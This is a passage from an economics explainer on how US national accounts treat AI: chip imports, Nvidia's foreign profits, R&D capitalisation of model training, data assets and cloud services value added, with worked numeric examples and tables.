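Epoch AI also projects that the error could reach almost two percentage points of annual growth by the end of 2028. The projection assumes that Nvidia's profits will keep growing exponentially, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

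Goldman Sachs found a gap in the same direction in 2025, using company revenues adjusted for price increases, foreign sales and imported inputs. According to Fortune (2025), the bank estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion. The two estimates cover different periods and activities, so the difference doesn't measure Nvidia's profit alone.

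This problem seems much smaller in other industries. Epoch AI had an AI agent review BEA's 414 detailed industries, and the agent attributed a gap of about $140 billion to semiconductors and about $4 billion to everything else. Epoch AI checked only some of the results and does not consider the $4 billion figure reliable.

### Growth in the exporting countries

Taiwan's statisticians do follow the ownership rule. According to Epoch AI, they count what Nvidia pays TSMC as a Taiwanese export and leave out Nvidia's sale to the server maker. In the rack example, a shipment worth $2.4 million leaves Taiwan, but Taiwan's GDP rises by only $0.4 million. Nvidia's $1.8 million is in neither country's GDP, so it is also missing from world GDP.

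Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth* names Taiwan and Korea among the few economies outside the United States and China where AI has clearly raised growth. It estimates that AI added only 0.1% to 0.2% to GDP in Britain and the euro area over the past year. Korea's gain also depends on the price of memory chips. Higher prices immediately raise the value of Korea's exports, but its real GDP rises only if its factories produce more.

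Carpinelli and colleagues report that Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of car parts. These exports add much less to Mexico's GDP than their full value, because Mexican factories import the most expensive components. In the example, a $3 million export adds $0.6 million to GDP.

Israel counts the chip designer's profit in its GDP. Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking chips, for $6.9 billion and kept it as a separate unit. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics counts their sale as Israeli exports. The bureau publishes GDP growth both with and without "exports that did not cross the country's borders", and most of the difference comes from Nvidia. The figures below are from Globes' *Israel's GDP growth reflects fast-rising Nvidia revenue* (2026).

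| Period | Israeli GDP growth | Without exports that did not cross the border |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | 7.2% | 5.5% |

CTech's *Nvidia accounts for 90% of Israel's production abroad* puts total production abroad at 25.4 billion shekels. Benjamin Bental, an Israeli economics professor, thinks GDP should include this production as a return on Israeli knowledge, but says it has nothing to do with employment or productivity in Israel. Jonathan Katz, chief economist at Leader Capital Markets, doesn't regard it as Israel's own growth, and points out that including it lowers the ratio of government debt to GDP from 74% to about 70%.

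A single data centre can therefore contain Nvidia networking chips whose profit counts towards Israel's GDP and Nvidia accelerators whose profit counts towards no country's GDP. If BEA adopted the ownership rule, it could publish both growth rates, as Israel does, to show how much of American growth came from chips made in Taiwan.

### The size and origin of US imports

American imports of computers and related equipment ran at about $150 billion a year before 2024 and nearly $600 billion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Exports also rose, from about $50 billion in 2023 to more than $150 billion, mostly because companies import chips from Asia, send them to Mexico for assembly into servers, and bring the servers back.

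Net imports (imports minus exports) have risen almost exactly in step with investment in computers, to around $400 billion a year. This is partly a result of BEA's method. BEA estimates investment in computers with a version of the "commodity-flow" approach, which its *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) describes as starting with manufacturers' shipments and adjusting them for exports and imports. An imported server enters the investment estimate through the import data, so when BEA revises one figure, it tends to revise the other. In the second estimate for the third quarter of 2026, it raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, as Econbrowser showed.

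Carpinelli and colleagues used customs data from Trade Data Monitor to measure server imports alone. These imports were almost twice as high in the first nine months of 2025 as in the same months of 2024, and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Waugh (2026) used a large language model to judge which product codes in US trade data are relevant to AI infrastructure, which includes more than computers. The model rated 645 of more than 18,000 codes as highly relevant. These products made up 23% of US goods imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Imports of them grew by 73% over the two years, while other goods imports grew by 3%.

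The growth continued into 2026. Horwich's *Much more than microchips* (2026) summarises Waugh's finding that AI-related imports in January 2026 were 111% above their 2023 monthly average, while imports of products with low AI relevance were down 14%. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of the 2025 total, and China supplied less than 10%, behind Vietnam and Thailand. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that about half of the total was computing hardware. The rest was mainly electrical, networking and cooling equipment.

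Waugh also calculated that the 2025 goods deficit of $1.2 trillion would have been $194 billion smaller if AI-related trade had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. Fortune (2026) quotes $265 billion of AI imports and $71 billion of AI exports from the same research. These differ by exactly $194 billion, so they are probably amounts above trend rather than total trade. Horwich puts total AI imports at $379 billion, which is too small to be 23% of US goods imports, so Waugh's percentages are a better guide than the dollar figures.

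Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimate that semiconductors, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28% of US imports in the third quarter of 2026 (Kommersant). Their categories differ from Waugh's, so the increase from 23% to 28% may not reflect growth in AI trade. Imports probably kept growing in the autumn. The goods deficit widened from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October, and Econbrowser notes that imports of capital goods, which include servers, increased.

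### Matching imports to investment

Four things make it hard to identify the imports that went into AI investment.

Trade categories are broad. The one that includes servers also includes personal computers, which households buy too. Waugh's method is more complete, but one of his 645 codes is refined copper, and imports of it rose by 150% after 2023. Copper goes into houses and cars as well as data centres, and traders may have bought some of it early to avoid tariffs. Waugh got similar results when he reworded the instructions to the model and when he used a simpler matching technique without a model. This suggests that the overall growth does not depend much on the model, but it cannot show where a particular shipment of copper went.

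Chips also cross borders as parts. Suppose an American company imports the chips for the $3 million rack at $2.4 million, sends them to Mexico and buys back the finished rack. Total imports are $5.4 million and exports are $2.4 million, so net imports are $3 million, which is correct. But if customs records the chips as semiconductors on the way in and as computer parts on the way out, net imports of computers are only $0.6 million. An economist who looks only at computers would conclude that the United States had produced $2.4 million of the rack. Econbrowser corrects this by adding semiconductors, but that also counts chips for cars and household appliances.

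The country of origin can be misleading for the same reason. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) points out that trade data credit a chip's full value to the last country that worked on it, often a Southeast Asian country where chips are packaged and tested, although 45% to 90% of the value may come from elsewhere. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* adds that much of the $40 billion in chips the United States imports was made domestically and only packaged abroad.

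Companies do not always install equipment in the quarter it arrives. If a distributor imports a server rack in one quarter and sells it to a data centre in the next, measured GDP is correct in both quarters, but the usual calculation of AI's net contribution is wrong in both.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computers | $0 | +$3 million |
| Change in inventories | +$3 million | −$3 million |
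| Imports (subtracted) | −$3 million | $0 |
| GDP | $0 | $0 |
| Computer investment minus computer imports | −$3 million | +$3 million |

Tariffs make the net contribution of AI investment harder to measure. In the first quarter of 2025, as companies stocked up ahead of tariffs, real imports of computers grew at an annual rate of 236%, more than twice as fast as investment in them (Carpinelli and colleagues). Some of those computers probably went into warehouses, so the net contribution looked too small that quarter and too large later.

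AI equipment has largely escaped the tariffs. Waugh estimates that exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related imports in 2025, and that the average tariff paid on these goods was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% on others. Buyers still had reason to hurry if they doubted that the exemptions would last. Kommersant attributes some of the imports in the third quarter of 2026 to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due to start on 4 December. The products it lists include solar cells and modules, which can power data centres, so this explains little of the increase in server imports.

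### The Federal Reserve's weighting

In a July 2026 note for the Federal Reserve, Soto and colleagues tried to solve part of this problem with a weight. They subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts from the combined contribution of their four AI-related categories. Subtracting all imported computers from business investment would remove too much, because some go to households, and BEA's tables do not show how many.

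They therefore reduce the import figure by the share of capital goods in trade:

w = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

Capital goods here exclude vehicles, and consumer goods exclude food and vehicles. The contribution of computer imports is then roughly:

−w × (computer imports as a share of GDP in the previous quarter) × (annualized growth of real computer imports)

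The full formula adds a small correction for compounding. Exports have a weight of their own, calculated in the same way from export data.

This method is inaccurate for computers because w describes imports in general. Suppose the country imports $600 billion of capital goods and $400 billion of consumer goods, so w is 0.6. If server imports then rise by $100 billion, all for data centres, investment rises by $100 billion but the method subtracts only about $60 billion. It wrongly counts the other $40 billion as American production.

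The weight also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If companies stocked up on $100 billion of foreign medicines, which count as consumer goods, w would fall from 0.6 to about 0.55, and AI's contribution to US growth would appear to rise. A weight based on who buys computers would be better, for example one that compared households' purchases with businesses'.

The choice of weight can determine whether AI's net contribution is positive or negative. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports the note's estimate that in the fourth quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 points to growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. If the weight was about 0.6, subtracting all net imports of computers would have taken off about 1.0 point and made the net contribution about −0.3. A weight of 0.74 would have made it zero.

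Soto and colleagues call the method imperfect and say it risks including trade in consumer goods. It also leaves out imported electrical, networking and cooling equipment, even though their total includes the data centres and power facilities that contain it. The low weight and the missing equipment make AI's net contribution look larger than it is, while leaving out Nvidia's profit makes it look smaller.

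## Model development and chip design as research investment

AI developers use much of a data centre's computing power to create new models. BEA treats this work, like chip design, as research and development (R&D) and records it as investment, on top of the investment in buildings and servers. Models and chip designs are harder to measure than servers because companies rarely sell them outright, so there is usually no price to record.

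### Why research counts as investment

Research can meet BEA's test for a fixed asset, which is use in production for more than a year. A company may sell access to a model for more than a year after training it, or make chips from one design for several years. But national accountants treated research as a current cost, like electricity, until the 2008 SNA classified it as an asset. BEA adopted this treatment in 2013.

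BEA can value research that one company buys from another at the price paid. It values research a company does for itself by adding up the costs, including pay, materials, purchased services and wear on equipment.

Valuing models at cost ignores their quality. If two models cost $100 each, both add $100 to investment, even if one is very profitable and the developer abandons the other. If competition for engineers doubles their salaries, the recorded value of the same model also rises, and only a good price index will remove the increase from real GDP. Brookings' *Counting AI* points to the opposite error, in which a developer greatly improves a model at little cost and the accounts show hardly any new investment.

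Any value above cost enters GDP later, when the company sells chips or access to the model. The spending measure of GDP appears to miss most of this value for chips that Nvidia sells abroad.

### A training run in the accounts

Suppose an AI developer spends $100 training a model: $50 on engineers' pay and $50 on computing rented from an American cloud company. For simplicity, the cloud company buys nothing from other companies.

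| | Model treated as an asset | Same costs treated as current inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's output | $100 | $0 |
| Computing bought by the developer | $50 | $50 |
| Developer's value added | $50 | −$50 |
| Cloud company's value added | $50 | $50 |
| GDP | $100 | $0 |

BEA follows the left-hand column. The model adds $100 to final spending as research investment. The engineers earn $50, the cloud company's staff and owners earn $50, and the developer breaks even.

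The right-hand column has no final spending because the developer has not yet sold anything. The engineers and the cloud company still earn $100 between them, but the developer's $100 loss cancels this out.

Developers' own accounts look more like the right-hand column. American accounting standards generally require companies to deduct research spending from profit straight away, so a developer can report a large loss to investors while BEA records an investment. The national accounts no longer treat spending on research and software as an operating cost. Brookings says they still treat most spending on building models that way, possibly because company accounts do. Brookings is right about the cost of retraining staff and redesigning work around AI, which BEA does not capitalise.

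The effect on GDP also depends on where the computing takes place. If the developer rents it from a data centre in Norway, BEA records $100 of investment and $50 of imports, so GDP rises by $50.

### Chips and models, gross and net

A cloud company's chips count as investment when it buys them, and an AI model counts as investment when its developer trains it. But part of what the developer pays the cloud company for computing covers wear on the chips, so some of the chips' value enters GDP twice.

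GDP treats all equipment this way, even though it looks like the double counting that GDP is supposed to avoid. A car factory's robots count as investment, and the price of its cars includes the wear on the robots. GDP is "gross" because statisticians do not deduct this wear. Net domestic product is GDP minus this depreciation.

Suppose the cloud company pays $80 for American-made chips that last two years. It charges the developer $50 a year, of which $40 covers wear on the chips and $10 pays its staff. The developer trains a $100 model in each of the first two years, and each model is useful for the two years after its training. The table leaves out what customers pay to use the models.

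| Year | Chips bought | Model trained | GDP | Depreciation of chips | Depreciation of models | Net product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $100 | $180 | $40 | $0 | $140 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $40 | $50 | $10 |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50 | −$50 |
| Total | $80 | $200 | $280 | $80 | $200 | $0 |

Over the four years, the investment adds $280 to GDP and nothing to net product. Net product rises only if customers pay for what the models do.

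If the chips are imported, which is closer to the American case, GDP over the four years is $200 because BEA subtracts the $80 of imports. Depreciation is still $280, so net product is −$80, the amount paid to the foreign chip maker. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but its cost enters GDP later as part of the models' cost.

The net figure depends on how fast models lose value. BEA assumes that software loses a third of its value each year, according to the BEA working paper *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026). At that rate, a $100 model would be worth $67 after one year and $44 after two.

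That depreciation may be too slow for a leading AI model. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. A developer could then spend about $33 on computing to match a model that took $100 of computing a year earlier, though statisticians might record part of the fall as a price change rather than depreciation.

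The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts also expects AI to depreciate differently from other software, but for the opposite reason. Its guidance for the SNA revision, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, explains that AI can improve with use, and gives the example of a clothing company whose AI learns which items each customer keeps. This reasoning fits a system that keeps learning from its own data better than a large model that its developer soon replaces.

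### Research or software?

AI development includes both research and ordinary software work. The Census Bureau's *2022 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2022) counts software work as research only if its outcome is uncertain and it aims to fill a gap in knowledge. Inventing a new training method qualifies, but adding functions to an existing program, fixing routine bugs or writing new software with known methods does not.

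Research and software both count as investment, so putting a project in the wrong category does not change GDP, but counting it in both overstates GDP. BEA takes research spending from company surveys but estimates in-house software investment from the pay of programmers and other staff. If a company reports $50 of an engineer's pay as research and BEA's software estimate also includes it, measured investment is $50 too high.

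Statisticians use averages to correct for this double counting. Estimates of investment in data raise the same problem, and Santiago Calderón gives the example of an occupation whose members spend 40% of their time creating data assets. If 20% of them work mainly on research, the 40% falls to 32%, and a similar deduction follows for software. If AI engineers do much more research than other software developers, a correction based on the average will remove too little.

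Accounting rules could also lead two companies that do the same work to report different amounts of research. The IRS explains that companies account for the development of most online software as software they use themselves, not software they sell. The standard for software they use themselves requires them to capitalise some development costs, which then do not appear in their research expense.

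### What companies report

BEA bases its research estimates mainly on three surveys. The largest one covering companies is the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The survey for 2023 went to 46,000 companies, and 71% replied, with a much higher rate among the companies that do the most research.

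The survey form has no line for cloud computing. Companies divide their research costs among pay, materials, "leased facilities and equipment", depreciation, "other purchased services" and several other lines. The Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) has the same list. A developer could plausibly put rented computing under leased equipment or purchased services.

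The Census Bureau tells listed companies to report the research expense from their annual accounts, so the research spending total should include rented computing if the company treats training as research in those accounts. But the published figures don't show how much of American research spending is computing.

A company that trains models on its own servers reports the servers' depreciation as a research cost, not their purchase price. This avoids counting the purchase as both equipment and research, but it makes the reported cost depend on accounting choices. Servers that cost $120 add $30 a year to research costs if the company assumes they will last four years and $20 if it assumes six. Unless BEA corrects for this, a longer assumed life lowers measured research investment.

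For international comparisons, NCSES also calculates a version of the total that leaves out depreciation and includes capital spending. Adding that version to equipment investment would count the same servers twice.

Official figures for AI research are few and old. According to NCSES, companies funded $29 billion of AI research in the United States in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. The NCSES survey defines AI broadly, covering speech recognition, recommendation systems and sales forecasting as well as language models. Highfill and colleagues say the government has not asked about AI research consistently since 2019, although the 2023 NCSES survey still included a definition of AI.

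The series also has a break in 2023, when some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the survey's definition of research. NCSES says this meaningfully lowered the total and that it will not revise earlier years. The 4.4% rise reported in NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* therefore probably understates how fast research grew in 2023.

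Another break in the data may follow, because the Census Bureau ended the BERD survey after the 2024 survey year and moved its questions to the broader Annual Business Survey, according to its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* page. Survey results also arrive too late for BEA to base its estimates for recent quarters on them. NCSES published the 2023 figures in September 2025.

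### Data as an asset

The 2025 SNA adds data to the list of assets. Until BEA adopts this change, it will treat a database that a company makes for its own use mostly as a current cost, even though a similar one made for sale can count as investment. The United Nations has asked countries to make the change in 2029 or 2030.

BEA has published experimental estimates to prepare for it. Santiago Calderón values data at cost, using the formula:

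investment in data = α × Σ (τ × W × E)

For each occupation, E is the number of employees, W their average pay and τ the share of their time spent creating data assets. The factor α adds the cost of equipment, electricity and other inputs. The values of τ come partly from the skills listed in online job advertisements, and range from 10% for software developers to 90% for data-entry staff, with data scientists at 40%.

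Suppose an industry employs 100 data scientists at $150,000 each and 200 software developers at $140,000 each. The estimate counts $6 million of the data scientists' pay and $2.8 million of the developers' pay. If other costs are as large as pay, α is 2 and the industry's investment in data is $17.6 million.

Santiago Calderón estimates that investment in data across the whole economy rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. Including it in GDP would have raised average annual growth from 2.14% to 2.21% between 2002 and 2024. The effect is small because data investment was already large at the start. It is worth about 3% of GDP and has grown a little over two percentage points a year faster than the economy, so it adds about 0.07 points (3% of that difference) to annual growth.

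These estimates cover customer records, legal files and much else that has nothing to do with AI. For AI developers, the difficult case is training data. Suppose $20 of the $100 training run paid for people to label examples. The Inter-secretariat Working Group recommends counting training data as data, not as part of the value of AI that a company makes for itself. Guidance from the UN Statistics Division recommends the same treatment for all in-house products, however much they depend on data. Santiago Calderón instead counts data made for research as part of research.

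| Treatment of the $20 | AI or research | Data | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| International guidance | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| BEA's experimental method | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Counted in both | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| Left out of both | $80 | $0 | $80 |

GDP is the same under the international guidance and BEA's method, so what matters is that BEA applies one of them throughout.

The revised rules also identify AI separately for the first time. The Inter-secretariat Working Group recommends showing it as an "of which" item within computer software, and IMF slides include the same subcategory. This would not change GDP, because AI software already counts as investment. The new item could miss much of the spending on the largest models if companies report training as research and BEA keeps it in that category. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that statistical agencies could identify "model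 capital" as a separate asset.

### How much companies spend on AI research

Company filings show where research spending is growing, but not how much of it is for AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's Economic Letter *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) scores listed companies by counting positive and negative words in their managers' sentences about AI on quarterly calls with investors. It labels a company "AI-positive" if its score is well above the long-run average.

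By the third quarter of 2025, almost a quarter of listed companies were AI-positive, and these companies accounted for all the growth in research spending since early 2024. Research spending rose 8% in 2025, and the very largest of these companies contributed 7 percentage points of that rise.

This is weaker evidence about AI research than it first appears. A company can be enthusiastic about AI while spending its research budget on something else, and the AI-positive group includes Apple and Tesla. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed.

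Korinek and McKelvey estimate the computing directly. They convert projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use into hours of work by each type of chip, then multiply those hours by the chips' rental prices. This gives $219 billion of AI computing in the United States in 2025. They assume that half went on inference and half on training and other research, which puts the latter at $109.6 billion, up from $45.2 billion in 2024 and $18.5 billion in 2023.

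The even split comes from anecdotal reports, because developers publish little about how they use their computing. Training would come to $66 billion at 30% of the total and $153 billion at 70%. The estimate also leaves out researchers' pay, so total spending on AI research must be higher than the computing figure, whatever the split.

NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* projects that R&D across companies, universities and government rose by $56 billion in 2024, to $993 billion. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of training computing rose by $27 billion that year, which would be almost half of the increase.

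The two figures measure slightly different things. Korinek and McKelvey value all computing at rental prices, while a company that trains on its own servers reports only depreciation and running costs. The 2024 total also rests partly on companies' projections. Even so, research spending on AI is probably now large enough to affect GDP growth noticeably, although BEA's estimates do not separate it from other research.

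### Models developed in one country and owned in another

A model's costs and its later income can end up in different countries' GDP. For example, a company might spend $100 training a model in one country, then record the model's $300 profit in another.

| Where the company trains the model | Owner | GDP during training | GDP from later profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American company | United States +$100 | United States +$300 |
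| Britain | American parent, which pays $100 | Britain +$100 | United States +$300 |
| United States | Irish affiliate, which pays $100 | United States +$100 | Ireland +$300 |

If the British laboratory does the work, the United States records $100 of investment and $100 of imported research, so its GDP does not change. If the Irish affiliate owns the model, the United States exports $100 of research, but the $300 goes to Ireland. American GDP would then include the cost of developing the model but none of the profit from it.

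As with Apple and its offshore subsidiary, one corporate group sets the price on both sides, so the payment can be too small. If the Irish affiliate pays only $60 for $100 of work and BEA uses that price, US exports and Irish investment are each recorded as $60. The other $40 of work is in neither country's GDP.

The BERD survey also has this problem. The Census Bureau tells foreign-owned companies in the United States to treat their parent like any unrelated customer or supplier. This keeps the reporting consistent but cannot make the price realistic.

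Company filings report research worldwide, so they do not show how much was done in the United States. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* reports that companies spent $832 billion of their own money on research in 2023, but only $635 billion of that was for work they did themselves in the United States. The rest paid for research abroad or by other organisations.

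## Value added by cloud providers and AI companies

A developer earns money from a trained model by selling access to it. The developer, the cloud company that runs the model and the power company that supplies the electricity all add value to the service. Whether total GDP rises depends on who buys the service.

### One payment through three companies

Suppose a customer pays an AI company $100 for a year's use of a model. The AI company pays a cloud provider $60 for computing, and the cloud provider pays a power company $10 for electricity. For simplicity, all three companies are American and the power company buys nothing from anyone else. The table shows how each company's value added changes in three cases.

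| | A household buys the service | A firm buys it and its output stays the same | The AI company gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $40 | $40 | −$60 |
| Cloud provider | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Power company | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Customer | $0 | −$100 | $0 |
| GDP | $100 | $0 | $0 |

If a household spends $100 on an AI service without cutting its other spending, consumption and GDP both rise by $100. If a firm buys the service, the $100 is an intermediate input. When the firm's output doesn't increase, its value added falls by $100, which cancels its suppliers' gain. The $100 may come out of the firm's profit or its employees' pay. If the firm cancels a $100 contract with a translation agency to pay for the service, the agency loses the value added instead.

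Now suppose the firm's output rises by some amount ΔY. Then:

change in GDP = 40 + 50 + 10 + (ΔY − 100) = ΔY

The price of the AI service cancels out when GDP is added up, so GDP rises by however much more the buying firm produces, whether that is $30 or $150.

Final buyers include governments and foreign customers as well as households. Carpinelli and colleagues count the Department of Defense's use of models on Microsoft's cloud as government spending, and a foreign firm's use of Google's American data centres as an export. When OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, the cost counts as research investment.

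### Revenue, losses and value added

Journalists and investors often add up AI companies' revenues to show how large the industry is, but this counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose a customer pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays $60 of that to a cloud provider, and the cloud provider spends $10 of the $60 on electricity. The three companies' revenues add up to $170, although the customer paid only $100.

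Carpinelli and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI buy most of their computing from cloud companies, and that Anthropic's main provider is Amazon. Part of what Anthropic's customers pay is therefore also counted in Amazon's revenue.

Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Such investments can raise a cloud provider's revenue without any new customers. If a cloud provider buys $60 of new shares in an AI company, and the company spends the $60 on the provider's computing, the provider's revenue rises by $60, funded by its own investment.

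When a cloud provider buys shares in an AI company that buys its computing, GDP does not include the share purchase, because buying shares produces nothing. It does include the computing if the AI company uses it to train a model, since the electricity, staff time and wear on the chips are real costs of production. An inflated price for the computing can overstate GDP. If the provider charges $60 for computing that other customers could buy for $50, and the AI company accepts this because it got a good price for its shares, research investment and GDP are both $10 too high.

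A company can lose money and still have positive value added. If the AI company in the example pays its staff $70, it loses $30 on its $100 of revenue, and investors cover the loss. Its value added is still $40, made up of $70 of pay and a surplus of −$30. Value added is negative only if a company spends more on suppliers than its own output is worth, as the AI company would if it gave its service away.

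A higher computing price can increase the AI company's loss without lowering GDP. If the cloud provider raised its price from $60 to $75, the AI company's loss would grow to $45 and its value added would fall by $15 to $25. The provider's value added would rise by $15.

Value added can be worked out from an operating profit or loss by adding back the costs that are not purchases from suppliers:

value added = operating profit + pay + depreciation + production taxes + research counted as output

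For the AI company that pays $60 for computing, and leaving out the last three items, this gives −$30 + $70 = $40.

Company accounts rarely give the numbers needed to calculate a real company's value added. They usually group costs by purpose, such as research or sales, so each line mixes pay with purchased computing. Highfill and colleagues point out that filings also may not separate American from foreign production.

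### What a rented rack earns

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as companies spent on building them. They start from the prices that three cloud companies quoted in October 2025 for renting a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, which costs about $4.5 million to install.

| Cloud company | Price per hour | Price per year | Time to recover $4.5 million |
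|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (EC2) | $762 | $6.68 million | 8 months |
| CoreWeave | $756 | $6.62 million | 8 months |
| Oracle | $1,152 | $10.09 million | 5 to 6 months |

The last column allows for running costs, which they estimate at $190,000 a year per rack: $105,000 for electricity, $25,000 for maintenance, $20,000 for networking and $40,000 for everything else.

Carpinelli and colleagues round the payback time up to about a year because the quoted prices leave several things out. Idle or broken racks, discounts for customers with long contracts, and the cloud company's own software and management costs lengthen the payback time, while charges for storage and networking shorten it. The researchers had no data on any of these factors.

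A one-year payback requires about $4.7 million in rent, or 71% of CoreWeave's quoted price for a full year. If discounts and idle time reduced the rent to half the quoted price, payback would take about 17 months. At a third of the quoted price, it would take more than two years.

The cloud companies' total revenue suggests that the average dollar of investment takes longer than a year to pay back. The three largest clouds had revenue of about $350 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2025, growing at well over 20% a year. At 25% growth, the increase would be $70 billion. Eight large technology companies spent $245 billion on capital in 2024, so a one-year payback on all of it would have produced a much larger increase. The comparison is rough, because Meta and Tesla mainly use their computing themselves and some of the money went into warehouses and car factories. But it suggests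 that a one-year payback applies to a rack rented out at a good price, not to AI investment as a whole.

Demand for computing seems to have stayed strong. Carpinelli and colleagues found that data centres were running close to full capacity in 2025, and in May 2026 Korinek and McKelvey mentioned rising prices for computing, which suggests capacity was still scarce.

Imports make the services look more important relative to construction. If the $3 million rack comes from abroad, building the data centre adds at most $1.39 million per rack to measured GDP. At $4.7 million of rent a year, the services would match that in a year if 30% of them went to final users, compared with 96% to match the full $4.5 million.

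Even then, a rack would add to growth only in its first year, unless its rent kept rising. Carpinelli and colleagues also expect a much smaller effect on income after depreciation, because companies must replace the chips often.

### Value added by industry

Carpinelli and colleagues support their argument with BEA's figures for value added by industry, which include services as well as investment. They add up the contributions of three industries to annualized GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The table shows each contribution in percentage points.

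| Industry | First quarter | Second quarter | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronic products | 0.03 | 0.17 | Phones, medical scanners, measuring instruments |
| Data processing, internet publishing and other information services | 0.24 | 0.14 | Web hosting, search engines, social media |
| Computer systems design and related services | 0.21 | 0.38 | IT consulting, custom programming |
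| Total | 0.48 | 0.69 | |

These industries accounted for about 40% of GDP growth over the two quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a smaller contribution from technology investment after subtracting imports, and they take the difference as a sign that AI services were already adding to GDP.

The figures are weak evidence for this. All three industries do a lot of work unrelated to AI, and computer systems design, which contributed most in the second quarter, consists largely of consultants and programmers. The total also leaves out software publishers, which Highfill and colleagues consider an important part of AI production.

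Even with better categories, rising value added in the technology industries would not show how much of their output went to final users. If an insurer spends an extra $100 on AI and sells the same number of policies at the same price, value added rises at the AI company, the cloud provider and the power company, but falls by $100 in the insurance industry. A total for only the technology industries includes their gains but leaves out the insurer's loss.

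### Who buys AI services

Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how computing and AI services are split between final users and businesses. They assume that a large share goes to final users because few firms outside the AI industry had adopted AI at the time. But the split depends on how much each group spends, and a small number of firms can spend more than all households together.

Korinek and McKelvey take nearly the opposite view. They write that the standard accounts treat most AI production as an intermediate good, so it disappears from the calculation of GDP.

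However, they estimate that American AI companies used $109.6 billion of computing for training and other research in 2025 and provided AI services worth $164.4 billion. If BEA records the research computing as part of research investment, about 40% of the $274 billion total counts as final spending. Whether the rest does depends on who bought the services. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

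| Share of AI services sold to final users | Final use, including research | Share of all AI production |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 46% |
| 25% | 151 | 55% |
| 50% | 192 | 70% |

Most AI production would be intermediate only if American businesses bought more than 83% of the services. That is possible, but the result also relies on the assumption that research takes half of all AI computing.

Korinek and McKelvey get $164.4 billion by estimating the value of the computing used for inference and multiplying it by 1.5 to allow for AI companies' margins. This counts computing whether or not anyone pays for the result, so the total includes free chatbots and is not the amount customers paid. GDP records no sale for a free service. If advertising pays for the service, the advertiser's payment is normally an intermediate input.

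In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the Dutch bank ING, Knightley (2026) cites data from Bank of America and PNC Bank showing that only about 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. With about 130 million households in the country, their spending comes to roughly $1 billion a year.

Household spending on AI services in the banks' data is less than 1% of the $164.4 billion that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for AI services in 2025. Even if the data missed nine-tenths of household spending, the share would be only about 6%. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes free use, so households' share of paid services must be higher, but it is probably still small, with most sales going to businesses, governments and foreign customers.

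Who buys AI services makes a visible difference to GDP growth. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI services rose by $96.5 billion between 2024 and 2025. If final users had paid for the whole increase without cutting their other spending, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, before any adjustment for prices. If American firms had bought it all and produced no more than before, it would have added nothing.

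Software is a harder case, because businesses use a lot of AI to write it. If a firm pays $100 for an AI coding tool and uses it to write software for itself, investment and GDP should in principle both rise by $100, because the firm has spent the money on creating an asset. But BEA estimates the value of in-house software from the pay of programmers and other staff, with an allowance for other costs. Unless that allowance rises with the firm's AI bill, the accounts will treat the $100 as an ordinary input with no matching output. If the firm also employs fewer programmers, measured investment in software will fall even though the firm is writing as much as before.

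### Exports of computer services

Sales to foreign customers are the easiest part of final use to look for in official data, because BEA publishes exports of computer services. Published figures for these exports differ by a factor of almost four. Carpinelli and colleagues put them at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while Knightley gives about $22 billion "annualised" for the second quarter of 2026.

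U.S. exports of telecommunications, computer and information services were worth $25.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $26.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Exports of Services*. The total for 2025 was $101.7 billion.

| Figure (billions of dollars) | One quarter | Annual rate |
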